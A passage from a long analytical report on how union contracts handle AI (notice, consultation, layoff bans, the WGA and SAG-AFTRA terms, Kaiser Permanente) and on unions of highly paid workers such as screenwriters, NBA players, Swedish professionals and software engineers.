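| Notice | Health workers at Kaiser Permanente | Kaiser will "inform the union, per local practice, of any new AI technology" that monitors performance | Install it |
| Consultation | Teachers at Heartland Community College | A committee will "make formal recommendations regarding any proposed institutional policies, tools, standards, or practices" on AI | Reject the recommendations |
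| Consent | Librarians, archivists and curators at the University of Michigan | The university may not "synthetically reproduce the voice or likeness of an actual Employee" without written consent | Use AI that imitates nobody |
| Payment | Screenwriters | A writer given an AI-generated script "would be treated as the first writer of the screenplay" | Start from an AI script at the full price |
| Retraining | Health workers at Kaiser Permanente | A joint task force will "identify education and training needs for the workforce" | Decide what training to provide |
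| Ban on layoffs | Staff at Eastern Illinois University | No layoffs "as a direct result of utilizing new or existing GenAI tools" | Leave vacancies unfilled, or lay people off for another reason |

Some consultation clauses require very little of the employer. At Miami University in Ohio, a committee will discuss "a process for reviewing the impact" of AI on librarians. The joint committee at Oregon State University has to meet only once a year.

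Early notice of a new technology can help a union more than it seems to, because the union cannot ask for talks on the effects of a technology it doesn't know about. If it learns of a tool before the employer buys it, it can bargain throughout the changeover, which is when the insurer's claims handlers had leverage.

Heartland must also show the committee its software vendor contracts on request. Normally only the employer knows the price of a program, and a union that knows it can estimate how much the employer stands to save.

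### Who has to prove that AI cost the job

The value of the Eastern Illinois clause depends on the words "direct result". Suppose a department has 20 lecturers who each teach 150 students. Enrolment falls from 3,000 to 2,700, and in the same year the university buys a program that marks essays. Each lecturer can now manage 180 students, so the university needs only 15 lecturers and lays off five. At the old rate, 18 lecturers could have taught the remaining students. Lower enrolment accounts for two of the layoffs, and the other three depended on the program.

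The university could reply that it raised class sizes to balance its budget, that the layoffs resulted directly from that decision, and that the software only helped lecturers cope. In arbitration over the meaning of a contract, the side that alleges a breach normally has to prove it, so the laid-off lecturers and their union would have to show why the university acted as it did. Most of the evidence would be in the university's budget papers and emails.

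The clause also allows attrition, because not replacing lecturers who retire is not a layoff. It does prevent the university from using generative AI as a reason to cut someone's "appointment level", for example from full time to half time.

Employers' public explanations of layoffs don't reliably show the cause either. Tim Newman of the advocacy group TechEquity told Axios that companies use AI as a pretext for layoffs to please Wall Street. But an employer bound by a clause like the one at Eastern Illinois has an incentive to attribute layoffs to something other than AI.

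Other contracts protect workers without requiring proof of what caused a job loss. The City University of New York has agreed that every course, online or in person, will have a teacher who holds an instructional staff post, so the union can prove a breach by finding a single course without one. Like the dockers' minimum gangs, this work rule protects the post even after the current teacher retires, though the university could still put more students in each class. The Pacific longshoremen's second pay guarantee similarly applied whatever had caused the lack of work.

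### The screenwriters' terms

Screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. They bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the main studios and streaming services. Under the contract that ended the strike, AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material".

This principle matters most when a studio wants a script rewritten. Without it, a studio could generate a poor screenplay with AI, hire a writer to fix it and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. The writer might also have to share the credit and could lose certain rights reserved for the story's original author. Under the 2023 terms, the studio has to treat her as the first writer, so starting with an AI draft doesn't reduce her fee.

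Studios must also tell a writer if any material they give her came from AI. A studio cannot require her to use AI, and she can use it only if the studio agrees. The two sides did not settle whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts. The guild reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids it, and the studios agreed to meet with the guild about their use of AI.

These terms protect a writer's pay and credit once a studio hires her. None of the terms in the guild's guide limits how much work a studio can get from one writer who uses AI, or stops it from filming a script that no human wrote.

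The 2026 contract kept all the 2023 terms. According to the WGA's summary, a company must now notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts, or the productions based on them, to train a commercial AI system that generates new material. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the contract does not set a rate or guarantee writers a share of the licence fee.

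Film and television companies were making fewer productions, which left fewer writers in work, and the cost of the guild's main health plan had risen 13% a year since 2019. The health fund was a key focus of the talks, and companies agreed to add $280 million to it over the contract. Most minimum fees rose by only 1.5% in the first year. A union can demand only so much in one round of bargaining, so the guild probably had to weigh payment for AI training against health cover.

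A contract with the studios also does not bind AI developers who copy scripts without a licence. In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven studios and streaming companies, asking them to stop what it called the theft of writers' work. In October 2026 it joined other entertainment unions in a court brief supporting The New York Times in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

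### "Significant additional value"

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, distinguishes two kinds of AI performer. A digital replica copies a real actor, who has to consent and be paid. A synthetic performer is an invented person, such as Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress who caused an uproar in Hollywood in 2025.

TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that, under the 2026 contract, the studios agreed to use union actors "overwhelmingly". If a producer wants to use a synthetic performer, the union can negotiate over it, and the producer must show that the synthetic would bring "significant additional value" compared with both a union actor and a digital replica of one. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argued that the comparison with a replica greatly narrows the exception, because replicas and synthetics can do almost the same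 things.

Under this contract the employer has to prove its case, whereas the lecturers at Eastern Illinois would have to prove theirs. But the contract does not define "significant additional value". Suppose an actor costs $50,000 and a synthetic performer $5,000. A producer could argue that the $45,000 saving meets the test. The union would reply that a synthetic is nearly always cheaper, so almost every synthetic would pass if savings counted. If the two sides cannot agree, the union can take the case to an arbitrator, and the first few rulings may determine what the phrase means.

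The damages may matter as much as the definition. In the same example, suppose the union won half of all disputes and could recover only the $50,000 the actor would have earned. A producer who used a synthetic would pay $30,000 on average, less than the cost of hiring the actor. The contract lets the union ask for more than the actor's lost pay, so breaking the rule could cost more than following it.

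The comparison with replicas also gives producers a reason to use replicas. The actor who is copied gets paid, but a studio that can place her in more scenes without filming them may hire fewer other people.

Members approved the contract by 91% to 9%, though only 19% of them voted.

### Politico and ZeniMax

Politico provides the clearest example of an AI clause changing what an employer did. According to Axios, the company introduced AI reporting tools without the permission of its journalists' union, and the tools made mistakes. The union forced the company into arbitration, and management dismantled the tools. The dispute was over the quality of the tools and the company's failure to consult, and Axios does not mention any jobs that the union saved. If the tools had been accurate and the company had followed the agreed steps, the union would have had a much weaker case.

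At ZeniMax, a video-game company owned by Microsoft, the union's contract requires AI to support workers and not to replace them. Management also has to notify the union and negotiate before it deploys a new AI tool. This protects workers more than notice alone, because the company has to delay the tool while the two sides talk, but the union cannot veto it.

### Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit health insurer and hospital group with more than 240,000 employees, has had a formal partnership with its unions since 1997. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of its nurses, technicians, other professionals and service staff. The Alliance and Kaiser let Kochan, Kelly and Minster observe their talks on AI, in which 17 union and 17 management representatives met six times between May and August 2025. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) calls the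 result a landmark, though it also describes the disagreements in detail. Kochan had advised both sides on AI before the talks, and both could comment on the draft of the study, which may be partly why its verdict is so favourable.

The main dispute was over when workers should have a say. The unions wanted to take part from "inception", when Kaiser decides what problem a tool should solve. Managers said the earliest realistic point was sometimes the planning of the rollout, after Kaiser had chosen the tool. One manager warned that promising to involve workers at inception would lead to grievances, because ideas and pilot projects start in many parts of the organisation and the two sides would argue over whether workers had joined early enough. The unions also asked for a list of AI tools already in use. Managers replied that this might not be feasible, since Kaiser's regions and units buy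 their own technology.

In the final text, Kaiser promises to take employees' input throughout the life of a technology, which "may include" identifying the problem. Because of the word "may", the unions would find it hard to win a grievance about being left out at that stage. A task force with five members from each side will discuss planned technology that affects two or more regions and make recommendations. More than 3,500 existing teams of workers and managers can suggest uses for AI in their own departments.

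The AI article doesn't ban layoffs itself but refers to an older agreement, one of the partnership's first achievements, that protects workers against layoffs during restructuring or technological change. Because the agreement covers both, a worker has less need to prove which one led to her layoff. It was already in force when Kaiser introduced electronic medical records. Kochan and colleagues think the agreement is why job security came up only briefly in the AI talks. Workers who don't expect to lose their jobs are freer to discuss how to make a tool useful, much as the German plants with works councils trained more of their staff when they introduced robots.

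Licensed professionals started from a better position than their unlicensed colleagues. When the unions asked to protect human judgment, managers answered that licensed clinicians can already overrule an AI system because the law makes them responsible for their decisions. The unions then asked what would protect the judgment of staff without a licence. The agreed wording gives people "the ability to intervene, as appropriate", which leaves room for argument over who decides what is appropriate.

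The two sides agreed on the AI text in August 2025, but pay talks continued. Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026), dated 16 April, announced the ratification of 52 contracts that raise wages by 21.5%. By then, the AI article's 1 April deadline for regional councils to assign responsibility for some of its terms had already passed. The task force was due within 120 days of ratification, about a year after the negotiators had agreed to create it.

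In March 2026 about 2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals in Northern California, who are not part of the Alliance, held a one-day strike over fears that the company was replacing therapists with AI (Insurance Journal, 2026). Kaiser called the claim false and said that AI would not make care decisions.

### Employers who declined

Ontario's hospital workers cannot legally strike, so an arbitration board sets their contract terms when talks fail. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) describes a case covering 14,000 health workers at 57 hospitals. Their union, OPSEU, asked for notice whenever a hospital expected to use AI. The board rejected even this modest request on 17 August 2026, finding that the contract's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI.

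That reasoning may help OPSEU if a hospital introduces an AI system without following the existing article, because the union can now quote the board's view that the article applies. But the two-year contract had less than eight months left when the decision came.

Some unions in British Columbia have not reached arbitration over AI. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) reports that employers in several industries there have declined to negotiate over it, as described by unions at the province's ports, hospitals and schools. The teachers' union asked only for a committee and said the employer would not discuss it.

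The union of 1,800 faculty and staff at the British Columbia Institute of Technology wanted to add AI to the contract's terms on technological change, set up a joint committee and have a human review any hiring or disciplinary decision made by AI. Chris Hudson, the institute's vice-president for people, said AI was changing too fast for the two sides to agree on wording. The union was not persuaded, but AI was not its top priority, so it dropped the proposals and signed a contract in May 2026.

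Crystal Braunwarth, who represents film technicians in the province, says her own union's contract already defines AI. The contract also requires consultation before an employer deploys an AI tool and protects workers from liability if, for example, a tool they were told to use infringes copyright. Some of the wording dates from American film contracts of 2023. She says that wording still works but needs a revamp.

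Hudson's objection applies mainly to clauses that name particular tools or tasks. A promise of notice, severance or continued employment doesn't depend on how the technology works. The Pacific dock agreement of 1960 protected registered longshoremen before anyone knew how far containers would spread.

### Four-year contracts and fast-moving tools

The speed of change is still a problem for unions. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. It measures length by how long a skilled person would take. In November 2026 it estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models had gone from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on METR's newer tests.

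The writers' 2026 contract runs until 1 May 2030. If METR's trend continued for those four years, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double 13 times. The trend may well slow, and writing software is a different job from writing a film, but the guild has fixed its AI terms for a period in which the tools could change greatly. American contracts usually forbid strikes while they are in force, so a union that discovers a gap in its AI clause usually has to wait until the contract expires to strike over it.

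One remedy is a reopener, a term that lets either side renegotiate a single subject before the contract ends. It has a drawback for both sides. Grout's hold-up argument implies that employers invest more when they know what workers will be able to claim, and employers are less certain of this if a union can reopen the AI terms every year. The union could limit the damage by reopening only the terms on severance and job security, not pay.

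The Canadian Union of Public Employees' 2025 bargaining guide advises branches to review the whole contract and add protections over several rounds of bargaining, rather than look for a single AI clause. It suggests using existing bans on contracting out to stop employers from giving members' work to AI. These bans may cover tools that neither side foresaw when they wrote them.

### No count of jobs saved

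Nobody appears to have published a count of the jobs that AI clauses have saved. Schleuss's figure is a count of contracts, and the MIT study of Kaiser ends before the task force began work. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* surveyed union members about clauses on monitoring and management by software, which concern how an employer supervises its staff rather than how many people it employs.

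Counting the jobs a clause has saved would require an estimate of what employers would have done without it. If a university with a ban on AI layoffs laid nobody off, that proves little if similar universities without a ban laid nobody off either. Researchers could compare employers whose contracts expired at different times, as Biasi did in Wisconsin, because some workplaces can adopt AI terms years before others for reasons unrelated to their plans for AI. The robot studies showed that researchers would also need to count the people employers never hired.

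### Workers without a contract

Few of the people most exposed to AI have a union contract. Some state laws reach further. Illinois has barred community colleges from using AI as the only source of instruction in a course. California limits the enforcement of contract terms that let an employer use a digital replica in place of work a performer would have done in person, which helps those who negotiate alone. A New York law preserves the rights and benefits of existing state employees when an agency uses automated decision systems. Like many union contracts, it does less to protect people the state would have hired later.

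In autumn 2026, three research institutes sympathetic to unions argued for a more ambitious proposal, spreading sector-wide bargaining in the United States. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership is sometimes not enough to protect workers when technology changes. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposes that Congress let states set up bargaining over AI between several employers and their workers. It also proposes industry standard boards, public bodies that set rules for a whole industry. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, produced with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, puts more weight on repairing the existing system through the PRO Act, a bill whose provisions include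 a ban on permanently replacing strikers.

The economic argument for sector-wide bargaining is that an employer who alone accepts a ban on AI layoffs may lose business to rivals, but firms bound by the same terms can't undercut each other this way. Sector-wide terms also cover people whose employers would never have faced a union election. According to the Center for American Progress' *4 things to know about sectoral bargaining*, the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has found that bargaining coverage is high and stable only where sector-wide bargaining predominates.

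Congress is unlikely to strengthen labour law soon. In *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining*, Rhinehart (2026), a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO, writes that Republicans have repeatedly blocked stronger labour laws and that President Trump has destroyed the independence of the National Labor Relations Board. This explains the interest in states. In *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement*, Block and Sachs (2026) point to 70,000 rideshare drivers in Massachusetts who won a union in spring 2026. Their centre at Harvard, the Center for Labor and a Just Economy, has also published a *Model State Sectoral Bargaining Law*, which would add industry-wide agreements to workplace contracts without replacing them.

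States have less freedom to set rules for employees than for drivers who work as independent contractors, because the National Labor Relations Act overrides many state laws on bargaining for the workers it covers. *Politics, Preemption, and Minimum Labor Standards*, an article in the William & Mary Law Review, urges courts to be stricter and strike down labour standards that states passed to bypass the federal bargaining process. It warns that the country will otherwise have no single labour law. Roosevelt's proposal would have Congress change the Act to remove the legal obstacle, but Congress has blocked other reforms.

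Employers object on other grounds. A paper from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argues that unions, after a long decline, now use standards boards and sector-specific wage laws to regulate employers instead of bargaining with them. A board can indeed impose terms on firms whose workers never chose a union. Supporters want boards to have this power because most of those workers have never had a union vote.

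Some on the left are suspicious too. The Nation's *Silicon Valley's Offer of Sectoral Bargaining Is a Trick* warns union leaders against accepting sector-wide talks in return for a new legal category of worker between employee and contractor. It predicts that "collective begging will replace collective bargaining". The worry is that industry-wide talks achieve little for workers who are not organised well enough to strike.

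Hollywood and Ontario's hospitals partly support this, since unions in both already bargain with many employers at once. The studios negotiate together through the AMPTP, and the writers and actors, who can shut down production, won some of the strongest AI terms anywhere. The 57 Ontario hospitals also negotiated together, but their workers could not strike and did not even win a right to notice.

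Wide bargaining coverage does not guarantee terms on AI. Sector-wide agreements are common in much of Europe, yet only 20% of unions in a survey of European service-sector unions reported having an agreement on AI. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* uses the German company Deutsche Telekom as a case study to argue that legal minimum standards combined with collective bargaining can lead firms to use AI to complement workers' skills.

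Dowrick and Spencer's work on labour-saving tools implies that sector-wide unions may also have more reason to resist AI than single-company unions. An industry agreement on AI might therefore protect more jobs for a time but delay tools that would have helped some union members. The German robot studies suggest that works councils can help avoid such delays.

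## Unions of highly paid workers: writers, athletes, Swedish professionals and software engineers

Some industry-wide unions have members who earn far more than the average worker. Hollywood screenwriters and professional athletes have strong unions, and most Swedish professionals belong to one. Their membership is evidence against the claim that skilled people do better alone. Acemoglu and colleagues predicted that a union which compresses pay will lose its skilled members once other employers offer them enough, but they did not model unions that set minimum terms and let each member negotiate better ones. The screenwriters' and basketball players' contracts both work this way, though the basketball contract also limits what the stars can earn.

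### Screenwriters

Under the Writers Guild of America's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026), a studio making a film with a budget of $5 million or more must pay at least $173,215 for an original screenplay with a treatment, which is a prose outline of the story. A rewrite costs at least $46,152, and a writer hired by the week gets at least $7,511 per week.

Most established writers earn much more because their agents negotiate each deal, usually for a 10% commission. WGA East's *Screen Compensation Guide* (2025) analysed nearly 800 film deals made under the 2023 contract. The table shows its findings for deals that guaranteed one rewrite and nothing else.

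| Writer's experience | Median pay | Multiple of the 2026 minimum | Highest reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the guild since 2020 | $100,000 | 2.2 | $350,000 |
| No screen credits | $100,000 | 2.2 | $500,000 |
| One screen credit | $200,000 | 4.3 | $750,000 |
| Two or more credits | $350,000 | 7.6 | $1,000,000 |

The gaps are wider for first drafts. When the studio guaranteed only one draft, the median fee was $450,000 and the highest was $2.25 million. So a strong union has not narrowed the differences in screenwriters' pay much, at least among those who get work.

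Some of the contract's protections apply only to writers paid near the minimum. A studio that pays no more than 225% of the minimum for a first draft must also hire the writer for a rewrite, so that she is less likely to revise the draft without pay. For an original screenplay with a treatment, the limit is about $390,000. A writer paid more than that has to negotiate a guaranteed rewrite herself.

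The guild also helps its members negotiate individual contracts. Members must send it their contracts within a week of receiving them, and it publishes what writers with similar experience earn. Writers Guild of America West runs a "Deal Hub" for members negotiating above the minimum. The German workers surveyed by Jäger and colleagues, who misjudged what other employers paid, had no comparable help. The Writers Guild of America's 2026 agreement also leaves in force any existing individual contract whose terms are better for the writer.

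### Pay for work that gets reused

Screenwriters also earn residuals, which are further payments when a company shows their work again, sells it abroad or moves it to a new platform. Residuals date from the 1950s, when television channels began to repeat programmes. A repeat fills an hour for which the channel might have bought a new script, so residuals compensate writers for some of the work that recordings displace.

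A film's credited writers share residuals of 1.2% of what the distributor earns from television and streaming, or $120,000 on earnings of $10 million. They get no share of cinema ticket sales. Residuals matter more in television. A writer paid the minimum for an hour-long episode of an expensive streaming series gets $47,460 for the script. If the series is on Netflix, residuals add $89,370 over the first three years, according to the WGA. Agents take no commission on residuals.

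Streaming has weakened this system. The University of York's *The Screenwriter's Conundrum* (2026) describes how streaming platforms threaten to replace residuals with a single upfront payment. The guild has responded with a bonus that writers get when a fifth of a service's American subscribers watch their show. According to the Writers Guild of America, the bonus for an hour-long Netflix episode written under the 2023 contract will rise from $16,415 to $24,622 if the show comes out after 1 January 2027. Only 4.4% of the streaming shows released in 2025 qualified, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited in The A.V. Club's *Only 4% of streaming output qualifies as a hit*.

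### A minimum fee does not create work

A minimum fee helps only writers whom a studio hires. In the 2023–24 season, television writing jobs fell by 42% to 1,819, according to TheWrap's *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes*. The most senior positions fell by 40%, so experience offered little protection. The Writers Guild of America's *WGA Writer Employment Snapshot* attributes the fall to the decline of cable television, cuts by streaming services and the 2023 strike, which shortened the season. The strike also reduced writers' total earnings, which dropped by $603 million, or about 32%, in 2023, though TheWrap notes that the industry had already begun to shrink.

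Screenwriters' pay had already fallen by 14% over five years, adjusted for inflation, according to a guild report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Despite streaming boom, median writer pay has fallen in last decade* (2023).

The guild also uses work rules. Since 2023 its contract has set a minimum number of writers for most series. Another rule keeps two writers besides the showrunner employed during filming, and the 2026 contract extends it to more streaming shows. These rules preserve jobs on each series, but the guild cannot make studios produce more series.

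### Basketball players and the limit on stars

The players' union in the National Basketball Association (NBA) negotiates a minimum salary, which in 2025–26 was about $1.3 million for a player in his first season and $3.6 million for one with ten or more seasons' experience. Players collectively receive roughly half of the league's basketball revenue. The league holds back a tenth of each player's salary during the season and returns only as much as that share allows. Each player's agent negotiates his contract with a team, within limits set by the collective agreement.

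One limit applies to each team's payroll. Ministry of Sport's *NBA Confirms Salary Cap and Financial Thresholds for 2026-27 Season* (2026) gives the cap as $164.961 million and the minimum a team must spend as $148.465 million. Teams can exceed the cap in several ways, but they pay a tax if their payroll goes above about $200 million.

The league also limits each player's starting salary. Hoops Wire's *NBA Announces $154.6M Cap, 10 Percent Increase for 2025–26* lists maximums of $38.7 million for players with up to six years in the league, $46.4 million for those with seven to nine and $54.1 million for those with ten or more. The average salary was about $12.9 million. Maximum and minimum salaries rise by the same percentage as the cap (Hoops Rumors, 2026), so the highest limit for 2026–27 is about $57.7 million.

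Stars would earn more without these limits. Michael Jordan earned about $33 million in 1997–98. Hausman and Leonard (1997), in *Superstars in the National Basketball Association*, estimated that he was worth about $53 million to the *other* teams, mainly because far more people watched games he played in. In 1999 a new agreement introduced maximum salaries for individual players, the highest being $14 million, with an exception for players who already earned more.

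Since the players' share of revenue is largely fixed, most of what a star loses to the maximum salary goes to other players. *The NBA's Maximum Player Salary and the Distribution of Player Rents* compared pay before and after the 1999 agreement, adjusting for performance, and found that the second-highest-paid player on each team gained most. Players on their first contracts earned less. Most future first-contract players were not yet in the union when its members approved the terms, much like the future dockworkers and printers whose jobs existing members bargained away.

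Hill and Groothuis (2001), in *The New NBA Collective Bargaining Agreement, the Median Voter Model*, attribute the redistribution to majority voting. An economist told New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) that in such a vote "the guy in the middle is the crucial voter", and that player gains when the stars earn less. *A Rising Tide Raises all Boats* (2026) divides the history of NBA pay into three periods and finds that the breaks between them coincide with new collective agreements.

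The majority holds down the pay of the most skilled members, as the model of Acemoglu and colleagues predicts. Those members stay because no other basketball league pays nearly as much. A software engineer with several offers would be freer to leave.

A salary cap limits what stars earn, but it also spreads talent across the teams, which may make games closer and raise the revenue that all players share. *Losing money to make money* (Vohra, 2023) describes another way stars can benefit from sharing income. In its model, players with less money suffer more from a long dispute, and the union decides by majority vote, so owners can get a cheap deal by outlasting the poorer players. Stars who share their income with those players can make the whole union harder to outlast.

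Baseball players have resisted a cap on team payrolls for decades, and on 2 December 2026 the owners locked them out over it. Inquisitr's *MLB takes $258.2 million salary cap pitch to fans as lockout begins* (2026) reports that the owners want a cap of $258.2 million and a minimum payroll of $180.2 million in 2028, and that the union calls a cap a non-starter. The owners have also offered higher minimum salaries and other ways to pay players earlier in their careers, according to *MLB offers higher minimum salaries while union eyes local media revenue sharing* (Gonzalez, 2026). If the majority-vote theory is right, the offer is sensible because it appeals to the many players who would never earn enough for a cap to limit their pay.

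Basketball players are not at risk of being replaced by machines, so their union is evidence only that collective bargaining can suit people with very unequal talents. But a majority that sets minimum pay can also vote to cap pay.

### Pay talks in Sweden

Swedish unions organise professionals such as engineers, accountants and managers, who resemble most skilled workers more closely than athletes do. About seven in ten Swedish employees belong to a union, and salaried workers are more likely to belong than manual workers. Collective agreements cover nearly nine in ten employees.

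Swedish professionals join unions partly for insurance. Funds linked to the unions run the country's earnings-related unemployment insurance, and many professional unions offer extra cover for members who earn too much for the standard benefit to replace most of their pay. A well-paid engineer may therefore join without expecting the union to raise her salary.

Many Swedish agreements for professionals leave the size of raises to the workplace, and some contain no pay figure at all. The managers' union Ledarna signed the first of these "figureless" agreements in the early 1990s, and they now cover roughly a fifth of Swedish employees, many of them in the public sector. They set out a process for pay talks, in which each employee meets her manager once a year to discuss her results and her new salary. The union can step in if the talks go badly. Other agreements fix the total to be spent on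 raises, for example 3% of payroll, which managers and local union representatives then divide among the staff. Collective terms on pensions, working hours and sick pay apply in both cases.

These employees still have a common reference point when they negotiate. Unions and employers in export manufacturing settle first in each bargaining round, and the rest of the country treats their percentage as a norm. An engineer whose own agreement sets no figure therefore knows what a normal raise is, and so does her manager. An American programmer negotiating individually would have no such benchmark.

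### The job security councils

Swedish unions have generally accepted new technology, and Sweden's employment minister said in 2017 that the country would protect workers instead of jobs. The law requires one to six months' notice of dismissal, depending on length of service. Job security councils, which employers and unions run jointly, then help dismissed workers find other work.

Employers and salaried workers' unions set up TRR, the largest council for private-sector professionals, in 1974. Firms bound by the agreement pay it a percentage of their payroll, for many years about 0.3%, or $180 a year on a salary of $60,000. When a firm cuts jobs, the affected employees get a personal adviser, often while still working out their notice. The council can help with applications, pay for training or advise on starting a business. People aged 40 or over with at least five years' service can also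 get a top-up to their unemployment benefit.

An individual would find this hard to negotiate. The council costs an employer far less than the severance a lone worker might ask for, partly because it pays workers much less, and partly because thousands of firms share the cost and most of them dismiss few people in any year.

The OECD reported in 2015 that about 85% of Swedish workers who lost their jobs in cutbacks or closures found new ones within a year, a high rate by international standards. TRR has usually reported that 80–90% of its clients move on to a job, a business or a course, and that most of those in new jobs earn at least as much as before.

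Laid-off workers in Sweden also seem to lose less pay than those elsewhere. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023) used the same method on records from seven European countries. Laid-off workers in Denmark and Sweden lost the least, while those in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much, mainly because fewer of them found another job.

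It is much less clear that the councils deserve the credit. TRR's clients are mostly educated people with steady work histories, and many would have found a job without an adviser. TRR's figures do not compare them with similar people who got no help. Denmark does as well as Sweden without a comparable system of councils, which suggests that policies the two countries share, such as generous benefits and public spending on retraining, may matter more. Sweden's 85% also covers manual workers, whose own council offered less support for many years.

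The councils might also do less in a slump that hit every employer at once, because advisers can place workers only if other employers are hiring. *Lasting or Latent Scars?* (Eliason and Storrie, 2006) followed Swedes who lost their jobs when workplaces closed in 1987. These workers had recovered much of their losses before the recession of the early 1990s, when they fell behind again.

### American software engineers and unions

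Few American software engineers have a union. An opinion article republished by IPS Journal puts union membership in professional and technical services at 1.3%. Still, several groups have organised since 2019.

| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| Contractors working for Google in Pittsburgh, 2019 | Won their election |
| Kickstarter, a crowdfunding company, 2020 | Won by 46 votes to 37 |
| Alphabet Workers Union at Google's parent company, 2021 | Open to all staff, but has no right to bargain for them as a whole |
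| Technology staff at The New York Times, 2022 | Won by 404 votes to 88; first contract agreed in December 2024 |
| Google DeepMind staff in Britain, 2026 | Decided to unionise, partly over military use of their work |

The Times staff won a contract more than two and a half years after their vote. They struck for a week around the November 2024 presidential election, but the paper's website and election coverage kept running. Software keeps running without its engineers, at least for a while, so a short strike costs the employer less than it would at a port. The contract raised pay by up to 8.25% and barred dismissal without just cause.

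Surveys suggest more interest in unions than these numbers do. In a 2021 Morning Consult survey for the news site Protocol, about half of American technology workers said they were interested in joining a union. In the Game Developers Conference's 2024 survey, 57% of respondents thought games industry workers should unionise. Both figures include many people who are not engineers, and a survey answer doesn't commit anyone to joining a union.

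For *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 organisers, including engineers, product managers and customer support staff, at 28 American workplaces. Many had begun organising after layoffs or after the company fired a colleague who had criticised management. Some wanted better pay or a say in what their company built. One data analyst said that interesting work had given way to labelling data for AI systems meant to automate the job. The analyst later learned that hundreds of people in India who did similar labelling had been laid off.

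The study is limited evidence about engineers in general, because all the interviewees were organisers, many of them recruited through activist networks. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns. The researchers also left out some results that employers could use against unions. The study's account of how campaigns fail is still valuable, because organisers have little reason to exaggerate their own defeats.

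### The objections engineers raise

Engineers who oppose unions often worry that a union would make their pay more equal. Minimum rates need not do this, as the screenwriters' fees show, and German firms with collective agreements still bargain individually with most of their experienced staff. But minimums do little for well-paid people. A minimum of $150,000 gives nothing to an engineer earning $250,000, and she might get a smaller raise if her employer has to raise lower salaries to meet it. A union may also cap pay. NBA players had no individual maximum salary until 1999, when a majority voted for one. An engineers' union could promise never to cap pay, but members could drop the promise in a later contract.

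Another worry is layoffs by seniority, in which the newest employees go first, however good they are. American unions have often insisted on this rule, but unions of highly paid workers show that it is optional. Studios and basketball teams choose whom they hire and keep. Swedish law requires employers to dismiss the last hired first, but it exempts a few key employees and lets employers and unions agree on a different order. An employer who can choose freely, though, can also get rid of expensive or outspoken people. A just-cause requirement, like the one at The New York Times, covers firings for misconduct or poor work but would not stop a layoff.

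Engineers also fear that a union would slow down change. Pay floors don't, because they leave technical decisions to the employer, but rules on consultation and staffing can. The evidence on such rules is mixed. Patents fell after narrow union victories in American firms, while German plants with works councils installed as many robots as other plants. An engineers' union that won the right, as at ZeniMax, to negotiate over a new AI tool before its launch would delay some launches, and many of its members would want it to.

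The fear that employers will move work abroad has the most evidence. In 2020 the NLRB's lawyers accused HCL, the contractor that employed the unionised Google workers in Pittsburgh, of moving some of their work to Poland in retaliation for organising. Sum and colleagues describe a company that hired support staff in the Philippines after laying off Americans. In another campaign, the law kept overseas colleagues out of the bargaining unit, and management portrayed the union as hostile to them, which contributed to the union's defeat.

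A minimum salary gives firms more reason to send work abroad if it raises the cost of American engineers. Staying non-union doesn't protect engineers either, since firms without unions also send work abroad. A union can add a contract clause against moving work, or talks before the work moves. American law generally requires such talks when a firm hands the same work to a cheaper contractor to save on labour.

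### What engineers could gain

The case for a union starts with layoffs. Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks job cuts at technology companies, counted more than 260,000 in 2023. A company that closes a whole product often dismisses its best engineers along with the rest, so a good performance review offers little protection. Sum and colleagues interviewed engineers who had been out of work for well over a year. One organiser recalled colleagues who would not join the union because they planned to find a better job, and wanted to ask them, "But where are you going to go?"

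A pay floor offers software engineers almost nothing, and the useful terms for them are notice and severance. Kickstarter's union was a few months old when the company cut staff in May 2020, and it negotiated four months' pay and continued health insurance for those who left. Large companies without unions were as generous. In 2023 Google offered its American employees at least 16 weeks' pay, plus two weeks for each year of service. As with the Miami Herald's printers, a rich employer that wants to keep its reputation may pay without a union contract.

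If an employer changes its mind about severance, a union contract is easier to enforce than the company's own plan. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and dismissed about half its staff, former employees sued, saying the company owed them about $500 million under its earlier severance plan. But a union contract may not survive a sale. Sum and colleagues found several unions that effectively dissolved when their companies were sold, often because the buyer acquired the company's assets and treated the workers as new hires. In one case most of the staff lost their jobs without severance. Another union dissolved after the company offered every employee a buyout and most left.

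Investors can add to the pressure. One start-up had assured its venture capital backers that it had no union activity, and lost its funding when a campaign became public. Managers then told staff that voting for the union would probably put the company out of business. The employees owned shares in it, so they risked losing savings as well as their jobs.

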